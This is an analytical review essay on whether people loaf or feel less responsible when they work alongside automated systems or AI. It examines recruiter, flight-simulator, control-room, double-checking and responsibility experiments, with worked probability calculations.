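If a capable automated partner makes people feel dispensable, their effort should fall as the partner improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which choices were correct. Each recruiter judged 44 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

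Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They judged four applications unaided, then eight with their system and feedback, and then, for the main test, 32 without feedback. The website recorded how long they spent on each application and how many times they clicked, mostly to open sections of the CV. The table's figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for those without it plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects. All figures exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

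| AI system | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Nearly always right | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with good AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, a difference well within chance, and opened about as much information. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow a drop of nearly five seconds, so some loss of effort remains possible. Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI made recruiters put in less effort. They spent much less time than recruiters with the worse AI, but the clear effect is that the worse AI made people spend about 50% more time than they would have without AI.

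The extra time is hard to reconcile with Dell'Acqua's own model, in which a recruiter makes the effort to find the right answer only if the machine's signal leaves enough doubt, and otherwise goes along with the machine. Recruiters should therefore check most when the signal is useless, and no system should make them work harder than they would without AI. Social compensation for a poor partner would explain the increase better. Recruiters may also have needed time to decide whether to overrule a recommendation they disagreed with. The number of clicks did not clearly rise, which suggests that they spent longer thinking about the same information. The extra time fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the main test to 8 in the second.

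Recruiters agreed with the better of the two imperfect systems on 74% of applications and with the worse one on 53%. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance, because a recruiter who ignored the AI would still agree more often with a more accurate system. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the system's, would agree with the better system on about 66% of applications and with the worse one on about 61%. Recruiters with the worse system agreed with it less often than that, and may have been looking for reasons to overrule it.

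The accuracy results have attracted more attention than the timings. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes the study as foundational, and Ethan Mollick writes in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with good AI made worse decisions than recruiters with bad AI or none. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes this claim and checks it against the figures. Recruiters with good AI were slightly more accurate than those without AI, and only one percentage point less accurate than those with bad AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The bad AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but the p-value was still .05 or .06.

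Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Participants read that the better system had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had been performing "well" and had made "some". He suspects that the words mattered more than the numbers. The eight practice applications are unlikely to have corrected the impression the words gave, because on average the better system would make about one mistake in eight decisions and the worse one about two. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

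His main objection is that the recruiters with good AI were right about 74% of the time, while the system alone would have been right 85% of the time. They could have done better by accepting every recommendation. Low accuracy in such a team therefore cannot show that the person was lazy, because the errors may come from too much independent judgement.

### Work labelled as AI-made

A machine might also reduce effort by making a person's contribution seem less worthwhile. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in nationally representative panels in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink enough water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some were told that a marketing professional had written them and others were told that AI-powered marketing software had written them. The researchers then invited participants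 to suggest a slogan of their own.

About a quarter did. The AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. The effect was clear only among the Dutch, at about 4.5 points. It was less than one point among the Americans, though the difference between the countries could be chance. The label also made rating slogans seem less meaningful, by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

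Offering a slogan took thought and earned nothing, so it is a reasonable measure of voluntary effort. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that fewer people offered one because they saw less need for human creativity once a machine had done the creative part, or because they felt less connected to the purpose of the task. The loss of meaning seems too small to explain the drop in contributions by itself. The two are about the same size in standard deviations, so meaning would have to determine almost completely who offered a slogan.

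Feeling outclassed by the machine is not a good explanation either, because people rated the slogans lower when they carried the AI label and trusted the software less to write a good one. Social compensation would lead people to contribute more after seeing work they thought was poor. The recruiters with the worse AI may have done this, but the people rating slogans contributed less. One difference is that the recruiters were responsible for every decision and had money at stake, while the people rating slogans could leave the campaign to others.

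An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by an AI system. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were as willing to pay or work to finish it. Nikolova and colleagues report that, among people who went on to a typing task to reach the ending, those who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words, but they note that this group was self-selected. Typing to reach the end of a story also differs from volunteering an idea.

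Neither experiment compared working with AI to working without a partner. Even if the Dutch result holds up, it shows only that people contribute less after AI than after a human professional. It doesn't show whether they contribute more or less than they would if nobody had written slogans before them.

### Which results measure effort?

In the table, a direct measure records work people did, such as searching, packing or writing, and an indirect measure records results from which a reader has to infer the work.

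| Experiment | Direct measure | Result with the machine | Indirect measure | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onnasch and Panayotidis, gift bags | Bags filled | No difference found | – | – |
| Cymek and colleagues, circuit boards | Area uncovered, search time | No difference found | Unmarked defects found | 3.3 of 5, against 4.2 |
| Dzindolet and colleagues, hidden soldiers | None | – | Error rate | .27 when the aid was wrong, .13 when right |
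| Skitka, flight simulator | None | – | Unannounced events missed | 2.44 of 6, against 0.18 |
| Dell’Acqua, 85% accurate AI | Time, clicks | No clear difference | Correct decisions | No clear difference |
| Dell’Acqua, 75% accurate AI | Time, clicks | Half as much time again, similar clicks | Correct decisions | 3 points higher |
| Nikolova and colleagues, slogans | Slogans offered | 3.4 points lower than with a human author | – | – |

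The only drop in a direct measure of effort was in the slogan experiment, which compared software with a human author and in which the software had finished before the participant began. The largest drop in an indirect measure was in the flight simulator, where the only evidence about effort itself was what students reported. People clearly become worse at noticing what a machine has missed, but the evidence that they have stopped trying is much weaker.

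Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest to separating loafing from misplaced trust, because he both told people how accurate the machine was and recorded how long they worked. But time and clicks don't measure how hard someone was thinking. Cymek and colleagues propose measuring mental engagement from the brain's electrical activity, which could show whether people who look at a board without seeing the defect are concentrating less than people who work alone.

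## Do two people check a machine better than one?

Organisations that worry that the person monitoring a machine will be inattentive often add a second person. Inspectors call this the four-eyes principle. It is the simplest form of human redundancy, and its logic comes from engineering. If a pump fails one time in ten, two pumps that fail independently will both fail only one time in a hundred. People are less likely than pumps to fail independently, because a person who knows that a colleague is checking the same thing may check less.

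In practice, two checkers rarely work independently. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes how industry inspects metal parts for hidden defects. German nuclear standards require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests independently, but the two inspectors often know each other and have probably seen the previous inspection's results. In other industries, the second check may be a supervisor reading the report. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that only about 1% of the double checks observed in hospitals were fully independent, even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

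Comparing one person with a pair monitoring the same machine also helps researchers separate loafing from trust in the machine. In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, students may have missed defects because they trusted the robot. People working alone and in pairs should trust the same machine about equally, so a difference in how much each person checks probably comes from having a partner.

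### Crews in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would catch the events that an automated monitor failed to announce. They used the flight simulator from Skitka's earlier experiment, with 48 two-person crews and 48 students flying alone. Each crew's pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

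During the experiment, the monitor failed to announce six events, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of them. It also gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed an average of 3.25. Crews did no better than individuals with either kind of error. Participants whose training explained both kinds followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the training did not help with the unannounced events.

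If a lone student misses about 31% of unannounced events, a pair who watch equally well and independently should miss fewer than 10%, or about 0.6 of the six events. An improvement that large would have been hard to overlook with 48 crews, so the second person added much less than the engineering calculation implies.

The reason is less clear, because nobody recorded where the students looked. Loafing is a plausible explanation. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to tell the pilot in time.

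### The simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Berlin counted how often people checked an automated system, instead of inferring effort from missed faults. Participants in their simulated control room supervised the system while doing two other jobs. In the 2016 version, these were ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and changing coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The system announced the state of one reaction chamber after another and the action it would take. To verify an announcement, a participant had to click on two buttons that revealed raw data such as temperature or pressure, and the computer logged every click.

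In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) assigned 46 people to three groups. The first group worked alone. The researchers told the other two groups that a crewmate was monitoring the same system in parallel, and told one of them that they would also track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. People who had a crewmate but expected no feedback checked the automation significantly less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting feedback reduced this effect.

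People's beliefs about their partner also affected how much they checked. In an earlier Berlin experiment by Marold, which Bertović describes, participants checked less when they heard that their partner was motivated to do well. Those who heard that their partner might be slacking put in more effort to make up for it, an effect called social compensation.

Two monitors may still be better than one, because each member of a pair can check less while the two together check more than one person would. The partners in these experiments were imaginary, and people working alone already checked so much that a pair could hardly have improved on them.

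Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured what pairs achieved together. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, either worked alone or shared the monitoring with a partner who sat next to them behind a partition and could not talk to them. If one partner found a fault, the other would not be alerted, but the trial would count as correctly checked for both. Only the team's performance would be evaluated. The automation gave 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes and never made a mistake, although participants had been led to expect that it might.

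People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 84.56, about 25% fewer. The gap widened over the session because people working alone checked slightly more as time went on and those with a partner checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

Pairs checked an average of 125.00 diagnoses, counting each diagnosis that at least one member checked. People working alone checked fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but their advantage then almost disappeared, except during one four-minute stretch later in the session. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel most of the gain from adding a second person to monitor the machine.

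*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, this time with failures for participants to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Together, a pair performed no better than one person. When people who shared the monitoring expected individual feedback, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and a pair then performed better than one person.

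Participants were to get the feedback only after the experiment, so it cannot have taught them to monitor better. Those who expected feedback had the same tasks and the same partner arrangement as those who slackened, so the others could have checked more if they had wanted to. This is better evidence of lost motivation than any of the experiments with one person and a machine provide.

People with a partner may still have redirected their effort instead of saving it. Each was solely responsible for two other jobs, and moving attention to those would have been reasonable. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on those jobs in 2016 but did not report it.

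Feedback may also work less well outside the simulator. In the Berlin task, people had to click twice to see the raw data, so a supervisor could have used the log to see how carefully each person checked. Many real displays show the raw data all the time, so an operator can look at it or ignore it without leaving a record.

### How much does the second monitor add?

Suppose that one monitor working alone catches a share p of the faults. With a partner, each catches only rp, where r is the share of their solo performance that people keep up. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability (1 − rp)², so the pair catches

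1 − (1 − rp)².

The second monitor adds nothing when this equals p, which happens at

p = (2r − 1)/r².

With r = 0.75, as in the Berlin experiments, the break-even point is about 0.89. Below that point, two people who each slacken by a quarter still catch more than one person does, but above it they catch less.

| One person alone | Each member of a pair (r = 0.75) | Pair together | Pair if neither slackened |
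|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 61% | 75% |
| 70% | 53% | 77% | 91% |
| 78% | 59% | 83% | 95% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 99% | 74% | 93% | 99.99% |

Adding a partner therefore does the most harm when the first monitor is already very good. Someone who catches 99% of faults leaves almost none for a second person to find, so if both slacken even mildly, together they miss more than the first would alone. If people slackened by only a tenth, the break-even point would rise to about 0.99 and a partner would nearly always help, whereas a partner would never help if they slackened by half or more.

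In the 2016 experiment, people working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, well below the break-even point. The formula therefore predicts that pairs would do better than individuals, and on average they did. The number of diagnoses that nobody checked fell by 40%, from about 32 to 19.

The sample was too small for the lack of statistical significance to mean much. Based on the published test, pairs could truly make anywhere from about 6 fewer checks than one person to 31 more. Two people who worked independently, each as diligently as someone working alone, would together have checked about 137 diagnoses, 25 more than one person. The data are therefore compatible with both no benefit and the full benefit from a second person. The test also seems to overstate the precision of the result. It has as many degrees of freedom (a measure of sample size) for pairs as for individuals, which suggests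 that the analysis counted each pair twice.

The best estimate is that loafing removed about half of the improvement a second person could have made. That is a serious loss for an employer paying two salaries, but it does not show that two people check a machine no better than one.

The 2018 experiments are harder to reconcile with the formula. If each person in a pair found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and the two people's misses were independent, a pair would do no better than one person only if people working alone found about 89% of the failures. If they found fewer than that, either the two members of a pair tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

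A wider literature search does not settle the matter. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found nine studies from outside healthcare, and in none of them did two people detect errors better than one. If pairs had a large advantage, at least some of the studies should have shown it. But two of the studies concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing, and these five are probably mostly the simulator experiments of Skitka's group and the Berlin group. The other four concerned proofreading and visual search.

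### Did the pairs miss the same things?

Even when two monitors each work as hard as they would alone, they can overlook the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to see or because the same reassuring message has misled them both. The calculation above leaves out these shared misses. If each monitor would catch 78% of faults alone and a quarter fewer when paired, a correlation of only about 0.2 between their misses is enough to eliminate the pair's advantage over one person working alone.

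The 2016 figures show no sign of such a correlation. Each member of a pair left about 41% of the diagnoses unchecked. If their omissions were independent, both would have left about 17% unchecked (24 or 25 diagnoses). The actual number was 19, which is slightly better, though with so few pairs this may be luck.

Partners in that task could be expected to skip diagnoses independently, because each probably skipped one when a sum or a coolant valve needed attention, and those demands came at different times for each partner. But the experiment measured only whether people looked at the raw data, and partners who look independently may not notice problems independently. The students who worked with a robot uncovered almost the whole of each circuit board and still missed defects. If two people both looked at the raw data and failed to take it in, the Berlin log would record two full checks.

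The flight simulator crews look worse. If crews missed 31% of unannounced events, as individuals did, and their members missed events independently, each member would have missed about 56%. Each would then have caught roughly a third fewer events than a student working alone, a larger drop than the Berlin researchers measured. A simpler explanation is that the co-pilot, busy with multiplication, contributed very little and the pilot performed much as if alone. The two may also have missed the same events, since both waited for announcements from the same monitor. The published averages combine crews and individuals, so these explanations remain guesses.

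The Berlin pairs also duplicated work, a loss unrelated to motivation. Together they made about 169 full checks but covered only 125 of the 144 diagnoses, because they checked 44 twice. If they had agreed to take alternate diagnoses, they could have covered all 144 with 72 checks each, fewer than either of them made. Ringelmann's men had a similar coordination problem when they pulled out of step. Splitting the work gives up the second check, but that check adds little in a task where one proper check reveals the fault. It adds more when a careful person can still be wrong, as when reading a scan.

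In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively. Talking lets partners divide the work, but it also lets one person's mistake mislead the other. The experiment compared only pairs, so it does not show whether either kind would be more accurate than one person.

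### One check after another

Many double checks are sequential, with one person inspecting a part or preparing a dose and a colleague checking it afterwards. The first person can make less effort because they expect the second to catch any mistakes, and the second can do the same because someone has already looked. The second person also often sees the first person's answer, and trusting that answer too much can produce the same result as loafing, as it can with an automated aid. Researchers have studied sequential checking less than simultaneous checking, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*.

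Bertović describes an early experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which students looked for 12 errors in a transcript-checking task. Some worked alone, and others believed they were part of a chain in which a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer would check before or after them. Those working alone made fewer errors than those in a chain. People in a chain did worse when they thought the other checker was highly reliable and better when their own work was identifiable. A computer in the chain is another checker, so the same reasoning applies to a person who reviews an automated inspection.

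Bertović then tested both positions in the chain with people who had some experience of materials testing, most of them trainees. In the first experiment, 29 people searched ultrasonic images for 37 signs of defects, once alone and once believing that a partner would repeat the task after them. They performed equally well both times, missing about one sign on average. This is weak evidence against loafing, because they missed so few signs that there was hardly any room for a difference. The same people also worked under both conditions and may not have paid much attention to the change in instructions.

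In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report attributed to a fictional inspector. Bertović had put 13 errors into it: three missing defects, eight defects with the wrong size and two false alarms. Some participants read that the inspector had many years of experience, which Bertović expected to make them careless. This information made no difference, probably because the report was so poor. Participants in both groups tended to rate their own performance above the inspector's.

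The checkers found more of the defects than the inspector had supposedly found, and they removed most of the false alarms. Bertović interprets this as social compensation, but correcting a few errors in a faulty report improves it with or without extra effort. Showing compensation would require a comparison group that searched the same images without a partner's report. The experiment shows that a second check can be useful when the first is visibly bad. It provides less evidence about the harder case, in which years of good reports have given the checker good reason to stop looking.

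### Can more people make a system less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A common-mode error is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Social shirking means leaving unpleasant duties to others, which is close to what psychologists call loafing. Overcompensation occurs when people who feel better protected take greater risks.

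*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes and criticises Sagan's simple model of shirking. In the model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six do nothing. Bunn showed that this result depends on subtracting a fixed number of points. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its previous value, it never reaches zero.

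The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective, assuming that they succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption about the second guard was plausible. He assumed a fall from 75% to 60%, which is a loss of one-fifth, and the Berlin researchers measured a loss of about a quarter. His assumption about the later guards is much less plausible, because most of the drop in effort in the rope-pulling and shouting experiments appeared in groups of two or three, and larger groups added little or nothing.

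None of the automation experiments described here put three or more people in charge of one machine. If each person's loss levelled off at a quarter, as the rope-pulling results suggest, three monitors who would each have checked 78% of the diagnoses alone would together check about 93%. But if each monitor would have caught 99% of faults alone, it would take four of them, each slackening by a quarter, to outperform one working alone.

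Shirking alone is therefore unlikely to make a large team worse than a single ordinary monitor. Sagan's other two reasons do not depend on how hard anyone works. A faulty sensor that feeds every screen in a control room will mislead five operators as easily as one, and a manager who knows that five people are watching may run the plant closer to its limits. The loafing experiments do not test either possibility.

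Bunn points out that adding people can also make each person more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also require at least two people for every critical task, which limits what one traitor can do.

Bunn proposed answering the question with data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. He acknowledged that the guards know when a test is taking place, so they are least likely to shirk then. Control-room drills have the same problem.

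## Do people feel less responsible when a machine shares the decision?

Diffusion of responsibility is the idea that people loaf on shared tasks because they feel less responsible for the result. The Berlin experiments measured the drop in effort but did not measure whether people felt less responsible, and the students who inspected circuit boards with a robot still said they felt responsible for the task. The claim that sharing a task makes people feel less responsible therefore needs separate evidence.

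The word "responsible" has several meanings. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. People can also be responsible because they caused an outcome or because they deserve the blame for it. A loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends has a duty to complete the task and may get all the blame for the outcome, despite having little effect on it.

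### Blame for a bad loan

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine working in a bank's loan department, teamed with either an AI system or a colleague. The team decided how much each client could borrow. Participants then learned that clients had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had found the team responsible. Nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake. Participants rated who was more responsible on a slider from 0 (entirely the partner) to 100 (entirely the participant).

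Three more studies brought the total to 1,801 people. They varied the mistake and whether participants judged themselves or someone else.

| Study and mistake | Person judged | Score when the partner was an AI | Score when the partner was human | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, falsified finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
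| 2, filing error | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3, unaffordable loans | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, discrimination | "Jo" | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4, discrimination | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The person's share of the responsibility was higher with an AI partner in all four samples, even when participants had to take the blame themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, but a result that recurs this often is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants still held the AI responsible as well. In the first study, those paired with it assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people also gave AI assistants a share of the responsibility, although they mostly described the assistants as tools.

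Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who could have decided differently. In Study 2, participants rated the employee as having more freedom than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's share. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. An experiment that varied the AI's freedom would be a better test. Two other explanations had less support. People paired with an AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

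Part of the effect may simply come from asking participants about punishment. One of the three questions in Study 2 asked who should take most of it. A bank can discipline an employee but not a program, so a participant who thought the AI had caused the whole problem might still choose the employee. The effect was smallest in Study 1, which asked only who was more responsible.

The bigger problem for the theory of loafing is that the slider measures a person's share of the responsibility, not how responsible they feel. Suppose someone would rate their own responsibility and a colleague's at 50 out of 100 each, but when working with an AI would rate their own at 30 and the machine's at 20. Their share would rise from 50% to 60% even though they felt less responsible. The studies also had no group that worked alone, which any test of loafing needs.

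### Responsibility before the outcome is known

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people divide real money with a stranger. A player who decided alone could take €12 and leave the stranger €2, or take €10 and leave the stranger €10. In the shared versions, a second player received the same amount as the first, and either that player or a computer acting on their behalf also chose a split. The unequal split went ahead only if both decision-makers chose it. Players knew that the computer chose each option as often as people had in an earlier session.

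After choosing, but before learning the outcome, the players rated how responsible they felt for it from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone, although either decision-maker could have guaranteed the equal split. Those who shared it with a computer felt another 2 points less responsible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sharing the decision with a computer therefore seems to have reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person did. Given the margin of error, people may have felt up to about 4 points more responsible with the computer than with a human partner.

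On another question, players reported feeling about 19 points more responsible for the second player's payment when a computer made that player's choice. This makes sense because the second player had no say and depended on them.

Feeling less responsible did not clearly change what people did. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among those who decided alone, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each version had only about 60 decision-makers. The experiment supports the first step of the diffusion account, but it cannot test the second because choosing between two buttons takes no effort.

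### Felt control while acting

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) studied how much control people felt during a task in two online experiments, reported in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They lost points for stopping it late and lost the most if it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others Bobby, a virtual partner with a smiling face, could also stop the circle. Participants felt less control when Bobby could act. According to Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, this drop disappeared when Bobby could only watch, so merely having a face on the screen did not cause it.

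Le and colleagues suggest that thinking about what a partner might do makes it harder to decide whether to act. This difficulty would arise before anyone knows the outcome. An earlier experiment with human partners, reported in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, supports this explanation. Participants felt less in control when they lost more points, and they also felt less in control when another player could act, regardless of how many points they lost. If they had been shifting blame, the other player's presence should have had the largest effect after the worst losses.

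Researchers disagree about what kind of partner reduces people's sense of control. Le and colleagues cite work by Ciardo in which a robot reduced it but a mechanical pump did not, which suggests that the partner has to seem to act intentionally. But in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, felt control fell just as consistently whether people believed their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

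Le and colleagues also used an indirect measure, the perceived time between a person's action and its result. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter than it is, and many psychologists treat that as a sign of feeling that one caused the result. Participants perceived a shorter interval with Bobby, which suggests they felt more strongly that they had caused the outcome. Yet *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an aircraft simulation in which the effect weakened as automation took over more of the steps. Psychologists also dispute whether the illusion measures agency at all. The direct ratings matter more here, because the diffusion account concerns what people consciously believe about their part in the task.

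People could feel less control without feeling less obliged to try. *Social Agency as a continuum* proposes that a reduced sense of agency may underlie social loafing, but Bobby's partners could have watched the circle just as closely as they did alone.

### How much did the person contribute?

People who feel less responsible when working with a good machine may be right. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how much people contributed. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, deciding from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. An automated system showed its result as a red or green signal. One system was right about 69% of the time and the other about 87%, and the researchers made the rectangles hard or easy enough that students working alone could do about as well as the systems.

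If X is the person's choice and Y is the signal, the person's responsibility in this model is

H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. Someone who always follows the signal scores 0%, and someone whose choices have no relation to it scores 100%. The scale is not intuitive. If the signal is red half the time, a person who agrees with it in nine cases out of ten still scores 47%.

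| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Best possible use of the signal | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The students contributed less when the system was better, and their ratings of their own contribution closely matched the model's predictions. But the weaker students contributed far more to the decision than they should have. With the better system, they did worse than the system would have done alone, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with good AI.

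Part of the drop would have occurred even if the students had ignored the signal. In that case, if their errors were unrelated to the system's, the more accurate students would have scored about 94% with the worse system and 77% with the better one, a fall of 17 points. Their scores actually fell by 25 points. The same calculation for the weaker students gives a fall of only about 4 points, but their scores fell by 31, so they clearly relied more on the better system.

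The measure does not capture effort, since a student who examined every rectangle carefully and then deferred to the signal would score close to zero. It is useful because it shows that a person's influence on the result can shrink while their duties stay the same. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that they contribute anything meaningful.

### Do people who give up responsibility also loaf?

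Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, looked for a link between responsibility and loafing. They asked 102 people, mostly students with part-time jobs, to read reviews of five cars and judge whether a company should buy them. A virtual assistant (VA) called ConsultantBot also gave verdicts, which actually came from a person and were not always correct. Afterwards, participants answered six questions about loafing with the assistant and rated responsibility on a five-point scale from "I was fully responsible" to "the VA was fully responsible".

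Participants who scored higher for loafing attributed more responsibility to the assistant. The correlation was 0.71, very strong for a questionnaire, but the questions used to measure loafing partly explain it. One asked whether participants had skimmed the reviews, which concerns effort, but others asked whether they had adopted the assistant's verdicts and whether it had made the task easier. Someone who adopted the verdicts for good reasons would score as a loafer and would be correct to say the assistant was largely responsible for the result.

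Other correlations suggest that the scale measures reliance as much as loafing. Conscientious people reported much less loafing in ordinary teamwork (r = −0.50), but conscientiousness had no clear relation to loafing with the assistant (r = −0.13). People who knew less about cars scored slightly higher, as they would if they were taking advice they needed. But high scorers also reported putting less effort into the task (r = −0.31), so the scale probably captures some real loafing.

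Stieglitz and colleagues conclude that social loafing occurs with virtual assistants, but their experiment cannot show this because nobody did the task alone or with a human partner. They also propose the term "smart loafing" for reducing effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. If the benefit of reducing effort outweighs the harm from the mistakes it causes, doing so is sensible, like the welding inspector's response to a good aid, and calling it loafing is misleading.

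The evidence that people in groups loaf partly because they can excuse it comes from all-human teams. Stieglitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Alnuaimi, Robert and Maruping (2010) in which 140 students in 32 teams used group software to think of ways to improve a company's image. Alnuaimi and colleagues explained loafing through moral disengagement, in which people excuse conduct they would normally condemn in themselves. Three such excuses helped to explain why team size and physical distance affected loafing: diffusing responsibility, blaming others, and dehumanising teammates.

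The software in that experiment only connected human teammates, so the results may not carry over to a machine that does part of the work. Each excuse would probably change in a different way. People can diffuse responsibility to a computer, as they did in the money experiment, but blame seems harder to pass on, judging by the loan scenarios. They also don't need to dehumanise a program, since it has no feelings to hurt and can't resent extra work. Someone who would be ashamed to leave the checking to a tired colleague may feel fine leaving it to software.

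### Can a machine share the work but not the blame?

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people take a larger share of the blame when they decide with an AI than when they decide with a colleague. Kirchkamp and Strobel's results indicate that people feel less responsible when they decide with a computer than when they decide alone. Both can be true because they use different comparisons, and the comparison with deciding alone is the one that matters for loafing.

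The welding example, where effort depends on the inspector's share of the loss and the number of faults left to find, shows how this could work. Suppose that a colleague who catches 80% of faults leaves the inspector with half the loss, and that an equally good machine leaves the inspector with 60%, because people find it harder to blame. The inspector's effort is 0.09 with the colleague and 0.108, a fifth higher, with the machine. But even if the machine could take no blame, effort would rise only to 0.18, against 0.90 for an inspector who works alone, because the machine would still make much of the inspector's effort dispensable.

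This assumes that people foresee the blame while they work. The participants in the loan scenarios heard about the complaints before anyone asked them who was responsible. A real loan officer makes most decisions when nobody has complained, and may not think about an audit until one arrives, when it is too late for the blame to make those decisions more careful.

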